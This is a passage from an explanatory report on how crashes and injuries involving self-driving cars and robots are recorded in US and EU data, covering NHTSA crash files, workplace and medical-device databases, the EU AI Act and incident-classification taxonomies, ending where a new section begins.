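The public data comes as spreadsheets in which each row is one version of a report. Suppose a robotaxi hits a cyclist. The operator files a report within five days and an update the next month, when it learns more about the injury. The company that built the driving software has data the operator lacks, so it files a report too. The spreadsheet then has three rows for one crash.

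To count crashes, a researcher has to keep only the latest version of each report and then merge reports about the same event. NHTSA adds a "Same Incident ID" to link these reports. But NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the ID can be missing or wrong when a company enters details such as the vehicle identification number incorrectly, so some duplicates may remain.

The division between ADS and Level 2 is also unreliable in older data, because companies sometimes filed one as the other. NHTSA has been working with them to correct this. In its own charts, NHTSA used to count a crash as an ADS crash if the vehicle was equipped with an ADS, but now does so only if an ADS was reported as engaged. Reports that do not identify the engaged system go into a third file, which is easy to overlook.

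First reports often understate the harm. A company may learn within seconds from the car's data that an air bag has deployed but not know whether anyone was hurt. It must update the report if it later learns of a hospital visit, but it does not have to seek that information. A crash first listed as property damage can therefore become an injury crash months later. NHTSA expects updates to about 9% of Level 2 reports and 4% of five-day ADS reports. Because the most recent reports are the most likely to change, a study should give its download date, as with the AI Incident Database.

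A more serious problem for Level 2 is that companies report only the crashes they know about. A robotaxi operator monitors its own fleet, but a private car may send its maker little or nothing after a crash. *Consumer Reports' CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, from the non-profit product-testing organisation, cites two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford learned of the first, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks later, and of the second, in Philadelphia, when federal investigators got in touch a month later. A carmaker with better data can therefore look worse simply because it hears about more of its crashes. The files also contain no mileage, so they cannot give crash rates on their own.

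### Tesla's two sets of reports

Tesla crashes appear in both files. The ADS file includes those of its Robotaxi service, which began in Austin in June 2025, while the other file includes those of customers' cars using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (Supervised), both Level 2 systems.

The ADS file held 14 Robotaxi crashes in February 2026, according to CBS News. It held 22 reports in July and 43 by the autumn, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. The median speed before the crash across the 43 was 1 mph. Tesla at first had the narratives withheld, so the public could not read what had happened in these crashes. The narratives became public in May 2026, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, which drew on an analysis by TechCrunch.

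The narratives revealed that remote operators were driving in at least two of the crashes. In July 2025 the safety monitor in a Robotaxi asked for help, and a remote operator took over, sped up and drove the car over a kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026 another remote operator drove a car into a construction barricade at about 9 mph. The reports presumably belonged in the ADS file because the system had been engaged within the previous 30 seconds, but without the narratives a researcher would probably have counted both crashes as software errors.

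Crashes of Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi built without a steering wheel or pedals, are split between the two files. AutoGuide lists eight from August and September 2026, four in each. The four in the Level 2 file involved prototypes that did have steering wheels, with test drivers behind them.

| File | Place | Speed before crash | What the public can learn | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | Austin, August | 5 mph | Drove into a large, water-filled pothole in a car park, with a safety monitor on board | Public |
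| ADS | Austin, September | Stopped | Another vehicle backed into its side | Public |
| ADS | Austin, September | Stopped | A pickup truck hit it from behind | Public |
| ADS | Austin, September | Up to 3 mph | Drove over a raised edge and a pavement and dropped off the kerb, with a passenger on board | Public |
| Level 2 | Philadelphia, September | 53 mph | Collision with a car on a highway, injuries unknown | Withheld |
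| Level 2 | Austin, September | 5 mph | Collision with an SUV on a highway, minor injury with hospital treatment | Withheld |
| Level 2 | Lehi, Utah, September | 11 mph | Collision with an SUV at a junction, minor injury | Withheld |
| Level 2 | Tampa, September | Stopped | Collision with a car on a highway, property damage only | Withheld |

AutoGuide says it used AI to write its article. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*, which relays a report by the car-news site Electrek, reports the same eight crashes and split. The August crash came before the Cybercab's commercial launch, which NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) dates to 3 September.

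The reporting rules help fill some of the gaps. Nobody was hurt in the Tampa crash, and property damage alone does not make a Level 2 crash reportable, so an air bag probably deployed in one of the vehicles. That would make the collision more violent than "property damage only" suggests. The two Austin collisions in which other vehicles hit a stationary Cybercab caused no injuries either. Tesla had to report them only if it expected more than $1,000 of damage or if one of the five-day conditions applied. It may also have reported more than it had to.

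It is less clear that the four test crashes belong in the Level 2 file. Under the order's definitions, a prototype of a system meant to become an ADS already counts as an ADS, even with a safety operator on board. The Cybercab is meant to drive itself, so its prototypes seem to belong in the ADS file. Tesla could reply that these cars were running the driver-assistance software it sells to customers and that a human was responsible throughout. The public data cannot settle this, because Tesla has withheld the narratives and usually withholds software versions too.

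The choice of file affects how safe the service looks. Both Cybercab crashes with reported injuries are in the Level 2 file, as is the one at 53 mph. In October 2026 Tesla reported no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles since January, but AutoGuide notes that this figure excludes miles driven with safety monitors or in the test cars. If the injured people were test drivers, their injuries may also be workplace injuries, which a different regulator records.

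As of autumn 2026, the public can read Tesla's crash narratives for its Robotaxis but almost none for its Level 2 systems. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, calculates that Tesla has withheld the narrative in 99.9% of its Level 2 reports. Tesla has filed about 85% of the industry's Level 2 reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes so far, so most public Level 2 reports don't describe what happened. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost no narratives. Lambert believes that Tesla's drivers cover more miles with these systems than other companies' drivers do, so Tesla's large share of reports does not show that its cars are more dangerous.

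Some of the missing information can be recovered from local news. Lambert's team at Electrek takes a fatal crash from the file, converts its time to local time and looks for a story that matches the city, vehicle and outcome. This can link a withheld report to a crash that the local press covered without mentioning driver assistance. The method works best for deaths, which newspapers usually cover, but it cannot recover Tesla's own account of what the system did.

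Withholding a narrative prevents outside researchers from checking whether the system or the driver failed, although NHTSA still receives the full text and can investigate. The order tells companies to keep confidentiality requests narrow and to bracket the specific words they consider confidential, which is hard to reconcile with withholding whole narratives almost every time. NHTSA keeps the text secret until its chief counsel has decided on the request, and it said in May 2026 that it would continue reviewing whether it could release more.

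### California's reports

California collects its own reports in addition to the federal ones. A company that tests self-driving cars on the state's public roads must report a collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 10 days if it caused any property damage, injury or death. California has no $1,000 threshold, so its data can include minor collisions that the federal data now leaves out. The DMV publishes the reports, including their descriptions of what happened.

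Companies with testing permits have also had to file a yearly disengagement report. A disengagement is a handover from the system to the driver because the system has failed or the driver has to take over for safety. The reports include the miles driven, so journalists and investors could rank companies by miles per disengagement.

This turned out to be a poor measure of safety. Companies judge for themselves which handovers were necessary for safety, so two of them can count the same event differently. A company that tests in busy city streets will have more disengagements than one that tests on a quiet road, even if its system is better. The measure also discourages caution, because a test driver who waits to see whether the car will recover, instead of taking over early, may improve the company's figure. A car with no driver has nobody to hand over to, so the measure is least useful for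 driverless cars, which now matter most.

The rules the DMV proposed in April 2025 replace the disengagement report with more specific ones, including reports on system failures, hard braking and vehicles stuck in the road. Reports on stuck vehicles could cover events such as a blocked ambulance, which need no federal report if there is no impact. A California law that took effect in July 2026 also lets police send a company a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule, which can create an official record even if the car hits nothing.

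### Should companies have to report less?

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants NHTSA to end Level 2 reporting altogether. It argues that the driver remains in control of these cars and that Level 2 features are becoming standard equipment. Roughly half of new vehicles offered them in the 2025 model year, and the Alliance says a reporting duty on that scale should come from a full rulemaking. It also says NHTSA underestimates the burden, because there will be more Level 2 crash reports than NHTSA expects and because a count of submitted reports leaves out the work of checking whether each crash a carmaker hears about is reportable. Under an older reporting programme, carmakers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022, and more and more of these will involve cars with Level 2 systems.

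NHTSA's estimate covers only the reports, so the point about checking is fair. But the reports are not spread evenly. NHTSA expects 43 companies to file 3,704 Level 2 reports a year, an average of 86 each. If Tesla continues to file 85% of them, the other 42 will average about 13 each.

The Alliance says that NHTSA could rely on the older programme and on consumer complaints instead. According to NHTSA's supporting statement, the older programme would be a weak substitute because its reports arrive quarterly, do not identify which vehicles had Level 2 systems, and include a death only if someone has alleged a defect. Owners can complain about a Level 2 system, but a complaint depends on the driver surviving the crash and knowing that the system was on. NHTSA also says that Level 2 reports have contributed to numerous investigations.

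The Alliance's other proposals would keep the order but narrow it by excluding minor damage, allowing five business days for urgent reports, and cutting the 30-second window to five seconds, in line with an international regulation on driver assistance that Europe uses. NHTSA has kept the longer window because it covers handovers and drivers who are confused about whether the system is on. A shorter window would also make new figures hard to compare with old ones. The Alliance would accept a national collection of ADS data if it replaced separate state and local reports. That change would put California's collection at risk. NHTSA also wants to replace what it calls a patchwork of state rules.

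Consumer Reports wants the order to continue and become stricter. It argues that descriptions of crashes on public roads should rarely, if ever, be confidential, although it accepts that some technical details may be trade secrets. Other carmakers, including GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota, publish nearly all their narratives, which suggests that a crash description does not usually have to reveal valuable secrets. NHTSA replies that federal law limits what it can release, but that does not explain why an entire narrative would qualify as confidential.

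Consumer Reports' other proposal concerns the Ford crashes. It argues that a carmaker with the technical means to monitor its vehicles should have a duty to find and report their crashes. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but it had not designed that system to send crash information. NHTSA has kept its definition of notice and points out that it covers information from any source, but a company that has not looked for a crash may still have no information about it. The proposed duty would add to the costs that the Alliance complains about, but it would also make the Level 2 figures depend less on how closely each carmaker monitors its cars.

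For now, NHTSA has rejected both sets of changes and kept the order as it is. For the permanent rule, it has invited more evidence on the 30-second window.

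## How are injuries caused by robots recorded?

Robots have no equivalent of NHTSA's crash file. In the United States, whether and where a robot injury is recorded depends on the setting and the victim's role. If a factory robot severs a worker's finger, the employer may have to report it to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator. If part of a surgical robot breaks off inside a patient, the manufacturer may have to report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. If a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian, the operator may not have to report it to any federal agency.

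OSHA built its database to track workplace injuries, and the FDA built its database to track faulty medical devices. Neither has a simple way to list every case that involved a robot, so researchers have often had to search short incident descriptions for words such as "robot".

### Severe injuries at work

OSHA's Severe Injury Reports are employers' accounts of injuries that led to an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. OSHA releases new ones every six months. The reports cover 32 of 54 US states and territories, according to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*, which also uses them. They omit injuries in the other 22, which run their own workplace-safety programmes. Those 22 include Michigan, a centre of the car industry and therefore of industrial robots, as well as California and Arizona, where many robotaxis operate.

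In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents in the reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. The researchers conclude that robots need guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot, because a system that only detects whole people may miss fingers reaching into a machine.

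Amputations probably make up a larger share of this file than of all robot injuries because of the reporting rule. Employers must report an amputation, including the loss of a fingertip, even if the worker goes home the same day, but they must report a broken finger only if a hospital admits the worker.

### Deaths at work

Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths in 26 years in the federal Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which covers all states. The census's compilers combine death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government records, and they usually want two documents to confirm that a death was related to work. Layne searched the descriptions of deaths for words such as "robot", "driverless", "exoskeleton" and "cobot" (a robot designed to work beside people), then read each match to check that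 a robot was involved.

In a typical case, a stationary robot at a large manufacturer moved under its own power and hit or crushed someone who was maintaining it. The robot was stationary in 34 of the 41 cases, and at least 24 happened during maintenance. When the description gave the task, the worker was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. State investigators examined one accident in which a laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was trying to remove debris from it.

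Accidents like these can happen even if the software works as intended. A worker may clear a blocked sensor, and the robot may then start its next movement while the worker is still within reach. For traditional robots, Layne mainly advises keeping people out of the guarded area and shutting off and locking the power before any unusual task. He thinks most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots. If those robots only repeated fixed movements, the AI Incident Database probably wouldn't count the deaths as AI incidents.

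Layne also thinks his search missed some deaths. The census's injury codes had no separate category for robots, and a surgical robot shared a code with many other kinds of medical equipment, so his search could find a death only if its description contained the right word. He suggests that also searching for "manipulator" and "effector" might have found more cases. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs the census, has since added injury codes to reflect changing technologies. The new codes may make newer cases easier to find, but they do not fill in missing details in older ones.

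More detailed descriptions can also make it seem that the accidents themselves have changed. Maintenance appears in 42% of the cases from 1992 to 2004 and 73% of those from 2005 to 2017. Maintenance may have become a more common cause of death, but the Bureau also gave its staff much more space for descriptions starting in 2011.

Between seven and nine people died in each period of about five years, while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. Robots may have become safer, but a death rate cannot be calculated from the census alone because it does not record how many robots American workplaces had or how long people worked near them.

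### Less serious injuries

Most robot injuries are too minor to appear in either of these files. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, looked for robot injuries in claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for medical care and lost wages after an injury at work. A keyword search of the state insurer's records found 2,399 claims that might involve a robot. Three reviewers rated how likely each was to do so, which left 1,076.

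About 85% of the claims involved only medical care or no more than a week off work, and the most common injuries were open wounds and bruises. The insurer received an average of 54 robot-related claims a year, while Sanders and colleagues' search of 32 states and territories found fewer than ten accidents a year. The difference suggests how many injuries a high reporting threshold leaves out.

| Study | Records searched | Years | What it found | Common pattern |
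|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | Federal census of deaths at work | 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | A stationary robot hits someone during maintenance |
| Sanders and colleagues | OSHA Severe Injury Reports | 2015–2022 | 77 accidents, 93 injuries | A stationary robot severs a finger |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio compensation claims | 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | Contact with equipment causes a cut or bruise |

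"Robot-related" has a broad meaning in the Ohio study. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion and similar strains, such as a back injury from loading parts for a robot. In 202 claims, the robot had no power at the time. A safety manager would want to prevent these injuries, but they aren't evidence that a robot failed.

The study also can't show how many of the robots used AI. Each description was only one to three sentences long, and in a third of the claims the reviewers could not tell whether the robot had power, so the descriptions are unlikely to reveal whether a robot used a learned model. The reviewers classed 76% of the claims as "collaborative", but this label does not necessarily mean a modern robot that senses the people around it, because the category included common factory tasks such as welding and moving materials, and the claims go back to 2001.

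The claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have helped, but they couldn't calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. The file also leaves out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. That may be why it contains only one claim for death benefits. Layne counted six robot-related deaths in Ohio between 1992 and 2017, though some of them may have happened before the claims data begins.

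### Test drivers hurt by hard braking

In August 2026 TechCrunch reported that test drivers for Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had suffered whiplash and sprains when their cars braked hard or swerved. It relied on injury data that employers had supplied to OSHA. According to BGR's article on the findings, *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, Waymo's contractor Transdev reported 11 injuries in 2025 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. Zoox's drivers described repeated sudden stops, some for road debris that did not exist.

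凤凰网's *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026), a Chinese article about the same findings, reports a total of about two dozen injuries for 2024 and 2025 and attributes them to sudden movements, not collisions. NHTSA's order requires an impact, so these injuries can appear in workplace data but not in the crash data.

The same sudden braking does produce a crash report if a road user following too closely hits the vehicle. In May 2024 NHTSA began investigating Zoox after two of its test cars braked suddenly and motorcyclists ran into them, as 凤凰网 also reports. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 to correct their braking. An investigator who used only the crash file would find the injured motorcyclists but not a test driver whose neck was hurt by the same kind of stop on an empty road.

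OSHA's datasets differ in which injuries they include. The Severe Injury Reports miss most whiplash and sprains, which rarely lead to a hospital admission, and they don't cover California or Arizona. TechCrunch probably used the injury logs that many larger employers send OSHA every year, which have a lower threshold for including an injury.

A log entry can show that a driver was injured, but usually not why the car braked. BGR suggests that Waymo's software may have detected obstacles that weren't there. Some of Zoox's cars stopped for a different reason: the whole driving system shut down in response to an internal problem. An investigator would need the car's sensor data to check either explanation. Zoox says that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles its test fleet has driven.

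The workplace data also covers only workers. If the same kind of stop gives a robotaxi passenger whiplash but the car hits nothing, neither OSHA's data nor NHTSA's crash file is likely to include the injury.

### Surgical robots

The FDA collects reports about medical devices in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report, while doctors and patients may. According to *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots*, a report concerns a device that may have caused or contributed to a death or injury, or one that malfunctioned in a way that could cause death or injury if it happened again. MAUDE therefore includes reports of malfunctions that hurt nobody, which NHTSA has declined to collect for cars.

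The largest study of surgical robots in MAUDE is now mainly of historical interest. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, built software to search more than 2.9 million records from 2000 to 2013. It first looked for the names of robots and their manufacturers, then used dictionaries and grammatical rules to extract details from the written descriptions. The researchers checked the results by hand. They found 10,624 events:

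| Type of event | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 8,061 | 75.9% |
| Injury | 1,391 | 13.1% |
| Death | 144 | 1.4% |
| Other or not stated | 1,028 | 9.7% |

The most common malfunctions included burnt or broken pieces of instruments falling into the patient (14.7% of all reports) and electrical sparks from instruments (10.5%). In about a tenth of the events, the surgical team had to restart the robot, finish the operation without it or reschedule.

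MAUDE doesn't record how many operations were performed, so the researchers estimated rates using figures published by the manufacturer. US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures over the period, which works out to roughly one report per 165 procedures. The researchers treat their rates as minimums because hospitals and companies don't report every event and the manufacturer's count may be too high.

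The number of reports per year grew about 32-fold from 2006 to 2013, while the number of procedures grew tenfold. Yet the rate of injuries and deaths stayed roughly level from 2007, at about 83 per 100,000 procedures, so the extra reports were mostly about malfunctions. It can't be determined from MAUDE alone whether the robots malfunctioned more often or companies became more willing to report problems that had harmed nobody.

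### Why a death in MAUDE may not be the robot's fault

A manufacturer must report a death if its device may have contributed, even without proof that it did. A surgical patient's death could therefore be recorded because a robot was in use, even if the fatal complication would also have happened in a conventional operation.

Alemzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Manoucheri and colleagues of 50 injuries and deaths in robotic gynaecology. In that analysis, 65% of the injuries were not directly related to the use of the robot, 21% were related to operator error and 14% were due to technical failures. The sample is small and covers one specialty, but the finding is a good reason not to attribute all 144 deaths to robots.

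Deaths made up 14 of the 71 reports on head and neck surgery but only 46 of the 3,194 on gynaecology. Surgeons in both specialties used much the same equipment, so the difference probably has a lot to do with the patients and the operations. It may also depend on how often hospitals and companies reported harmless malfunctions in each specialty.

The labels can also understate harm. The researchers found 160 reports that described an injury but were labelled "Malfunction" or "Other". A search limited to reports labelled "Injury" would have missed them.

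### Does MAUDE record AI?

In the period that Alemzadeh and colleagues studied, "surgical robot" usually meant the da Vinci, a machine that turns a surgeon's hand movements into smaller movements of instruments inside the patient. Because the surgeon makes the decisions, most of these events were robot failures but not AI failures.

Unlike a workplace report that mentions only "a robot", a MAUDE report names the device and its manufacturer, so a researcher can look up what the product does. But the main fields that Alemzadeh and colleagues describe do not include one for AI. If a learned model misidentified tissue and the robot cut in the wrong place, a researcher could find the model's role only if someone had mentioned it in the description.

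Newer studies tend to be narrower. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) examined 521 reports from 2017 to 2021 about robots used in hip replacements. The reports described 546 separate events, of which 304 (56%) were hardware failures during surgery. A later review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still calls the 2000–2013 figures the most comprehensive available. Using those figures to assess today's surgical robots means relying on data about machines and reporting habits from more than ten years ago.

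### Robots in homes and public places

Most recorded robot injuries in other countries also happen in factories. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents in South Korea from 2009 to 2019 in which robot-related work injured an operator, 355 of them in manufacturing. Figures like these can't show that robots are safer outside factories, because they cover only workers and leave out customers, children and passers-by.

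Drones have the clearest reporting rule. Part 107 of the US aviation rules covers most commercial flights by small drones. Under it, the pilot must tell the Federal Aviation Administration within 10 days if someone is seriously injured or loses consciousness, or if the drone does more than $500 of damage to someone else's property. The rule depends on the outcome, so it applies whether a person or software was steering.

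Household robots come under general consumer law. US manufacturers and sellers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission when they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or of an unreasonable risk of serious injury. They do not have to report every injury, so if a robot lawnmower cuts a child's foot, the manufacturer has to judge whether the accident points to a dangerous product. Surveys of hospital emergency departments may also record the injury. In the EU, general product-safety law requires manufacturers to report accidents in which a consumer product causes death or serious harm to health.

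It is less clear where injuries caused by delivery robots are recorded. NHTSA's order covers motor vehicles, so it probably doesn't apply to small robots that travel on the sidewalk. The reported Serve Robotics crash in Chicago became public through the news. A city that issues permits for such robots can require operators to report collisions, but those records would be local and hard to combine. If a delivery robot injures someone at work badly enough, that person's employer may have to report the injury to OSHA, even if the employer has no connection with the robot.

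Which rule applies to a humanoid also depends on the setting. If a humanoid breaks a factory worker's leg, the injury could lead to a Severe Injury Report. If the same machine kicks a spectator at a public event, the injury may not count as either a workplace accident or a consumer product accident. News reports and lawsuits may then be the only public sources.

### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act could in principle fill some of these gaps, because its reporting duty depends on whether AI is involved. Article 73 applies to the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it. A provider that finds its system caused a serious incident, or is reasonably likely to have done so, must notify the authorities in the country where the incident happened.

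The provider must report immediately, and at the latest by the applicable deadline of 2, 10 or 15 days after it learns of the incident. If it doesn't yet have all the facts, it can send an incomplete report and add to it later.

The 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI to two dates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws. The first group includes AI for biometrics, employment and education, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

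It is less clear whether the postponement formally covers Article 73, which is in a separate chapter from the main requirements for high-risk systems. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the postponed provisions as those "defining the legal framework for high-risk AI systems". Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until that framework applies.

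Even then, Article 73 will probably cover few robots. Road vehicles fall outside it because they are listed in Section B of Annex I, the second of the Act's two lists of products with their own safety laws. Drones were already on that list, and the amendment added machinery, a change that Orrick says reduces the number of obligations that apply. Industrial robots count as machinery, and many delivery robots and humanoids probably do too, so their manufacturers would seem to have no duty to report injuries under Article 73.

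Surgical robots are on the other list, but Article 73 requires reports on AI medical devices only for breaches of fundamental rights. Manufacturers report patient injuries under the EU's medical-device rules instead.

A robot on the second list could still come under Article 73 because of what it is used for. For example, a security robot that identifies people by their faces might count as a high-risk biometric system. The European Commission must adopt a further act by August 2028 to clarify how the AI Act and the product-safety laws apply together.

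## Which schemes classify incidents, and do annotators agree?

An injury report can describe the robot and the wound without showing whether AI was involved in the accident. Taxonomies can add this detail by giving annotators a fixed set of categories and questions to apply to each incident. A researcher can then find, for example, every robot that damaged property because it failed to detect an obstacle. The AIID hosts three main taxonomies. CSET's covers the harm. Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) covers the technology and how it failed. The MIT causal taxonomy covers whether a human or an AI caused the event, with what intent, and when.

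### What the three taxonomies record

Annotators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, decide whether an incident in the AI Incident Database involved AI harm. According to the database's *CSETv1 Charts*, someone or something must have experienced harm or a risk of it, and that harm must be directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. Annotators placed 28 incidents in transportation and storage, of which 21 met CSET's definition, and three in manufacturing, of which none did.

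CSET's annotators also separate tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm is injury, loss or damage that someone can observe, such as a broken leg. Intangible harm usually can't be observed directly and often depends on social norms. If a security robot films people through their windows, the loss of privacy is intangible.

GMF annotators record what the system was for, how it worked and what failed technically. They often have to infer these details from news reports, so they mark a label "known" if it almost certainly applies and "potential" if it probably does, and attach the supporting passage from the report.

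The counts on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page suggest that annotators can usually tell from a news story what a robot was supposed to do, but often have to guess which kind of model it used. Autonomous driving is the most common known goal, with 37 incidents, while the most common potential goals have only one incident each. For technology, the convolutional neural network, a type of model often used to recognise images, is a known label in 47 incidents and a potential one in 39.

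Annotators gave 68 incidents the known label "generalization failure", which broadly means that a model did badly in conditions unlike those it had learned from. "Known" here is an outsider's judgement, and an investigator did not necessarily confirm the cause in all 68.

The MIT causal taxonomy has three fields. "Entity" records the main cause, either AI or a human. "Intent" records whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal. "Timing" records whether the event came before or after deployment, meaning use by end users and not just developers. Each field also has an "other" option. The taxonomy comes from MIT's AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks described in earlier research, so its definitions were written for possible risks rather than past events.

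MIT's separate domain taxonomy sorts incidents by type of risk, but it is too coarse to help much with robots. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page lists 261 incidents under the domain "system safety, failures and limitations", and 253 under one of that domain's subdomains, "lack of capability or robustness". A robot that fails to detect a glass wall and a chatbot that gets a sum wrong could both have that label.

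Incident 1567, in which a Serve Robotics delivery robot reportedly failed to detect a glass bus shelter in Chicago, is simple to label. The table shows the labels that the definitions suggest if the crash broke the glass and hurt nobody. These are not published labels, because CSET had stopped annotating by then.

| Taxonomy | Field | Likely label | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Harm | Tangible: property damage | An injury, which would add harm to health |
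| CSET | Autonomy | Level 1, no human oversight at the time | A remote operator who was watching and could intervene, which would make it Level 2 |
| GMF | Goal | Autonomous driving (known) | – |
| GMF | Method | Visual object detection (potential) | Details of the robot's sensors and models |
| GMF | Failure | Generalization failure (potential) | Evidence that a sensor could not register glass |
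| MIT causal | Entity | AI | Evidence that a developer's decision was the main cause |
| MIT causal | Intent | Unintentional | – |
| MIT causal | Timing | After deployment | – |

Annotators can reasonably disagree about "Entity" because MIT's definition of a human cause includes choosing poor training data. If the robot missed the glass because its developers had trained it on too few glass shelters, one annotator could choose "AI" and another "human".

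### How many incidents have labels?

When the AIID held just over 750 incidents, 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. The database has since roughly doubled. CSET says it annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped, so its labels can't show whether the harm from robots has changed since then.

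| Labels | Who assigns them | Incidents covered | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET harm taxonomy | Two people per incident | 214, later nearly 300 | Peer review, then random quality control |
| GMF | People with technical knowledge | 188 | Supporting text and reasons, open to later review |
| MIT taxonomies in the AIID | A language model | 988 | Spot checks |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | A language model | 1,600 | Spot checks and a ten-incident pilot |

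CSET has the most thorough checks. Two annotators classify each incident independently, and CSET peer-reviews the results. The AIID also hosts individual annotators' labels as separate sets, such as *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, so a researcher could calculate how often they agreed. *Lessons for Editors* gives no agreement rate, but it reports that clearer definitions, examples and questions reduced the differences between annotators. Some differences remained, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal backgrounds.

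Each GMF label comes with a quoted passage and the annotator's reasons, so anyone who doubts the label can check it. Reviewers can later change "potential" to "known" or the reverse. This helps people challenge and correct individual labels, but it does not measure how often two annotators would choose the same label.

### Labelling by language model

Labeling incidents by hand takes a long time. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) presented a proof of concept in which a language model reads the AIID's reports and assigns the labels. It became the AI Incident Tracker, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative publishes and Arcola AI runs. According to the initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker covers 1,600 incidents.

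The AI Incident Tracker (2025) combines parts of all three schemes. It uses MIT's causal and domain taxonomies and a severity scale based on CSET's harm categories. A June 2025 update added each system's main goal, using categories based on GMF. The model also lists possible causes and flags ambiguities, which can help readers find the entries that most need checking.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative claims on several pages that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and refers to a forthcoming article. But it writes on the tracker's main page that a systematic validation study has not been completed. The published test behind the claim is a pilot in its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

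In the pilot, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently labelled ten incidents, using only the AIID's reports and the same instructions as the model. The researchers measured how often the two agreed, then had them discuss their differences and agree on a consensus label for each rating. Eight language models labelled the same incidents, and the researchers compared the models' answers with the consensus.

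For ratings with a natural order, such as severity, the researchers used quadratic weighted kappa. Each disagreement incurs a penalty equal to the square of its size, so a gap of three levels costs nine times as much as a gap of one. The score is then

kappa = 1 − (observed penalty ÷ penalty expected by chance)

The reviewers' agreement with each other scored only 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the EU AI Act's risk levels, which run from minimal to unacceptable. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

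Several models matched or beat the reviewers' agreement on severity, domain and cause with the original instructions. They did much worse on the EU risk level, where four of the eight scored below zero. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the models' reasoning and proposed five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the reviewers' agreement on all five sets of labels.

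This is weak support for the claim. The researchers developed and tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones. The Initiative acknowledges this and plans to keep a separate set of incidents for future checks. Only two of the ten incidents came from the domain that contains most robot failures.

The comparison also probably favours the models. The researchers compared each reviewer with the other, who makes mistakes, but compared the models with a consensus two people reached after discussion. A third expert, no better than the first two, might also have agreed more with the consensus than the reviewers did with each other.

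Matching a kappa of 0.31 isn't impressive either, although the score may understate how well the reviewers agreed. They rated ten types of harm for every incident, and most incidents probably involved only one or two. If nearly all the ratings are at the bottom of the scale, the agreement expected by chance is high, so a few disagreements can produce a low kappa.

It is also unclear how far the pilot's results apply to the labels now online. The tracker used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, during the pilot, and the Initiative planned to relabel every incident with a new model and instructions. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page listed 35% of incidents at the EU's "high" risk level, while the newer figure is 26%. Relabelling could explain the drop, but so could the incidents added in between.

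### A test on vehicle injuries

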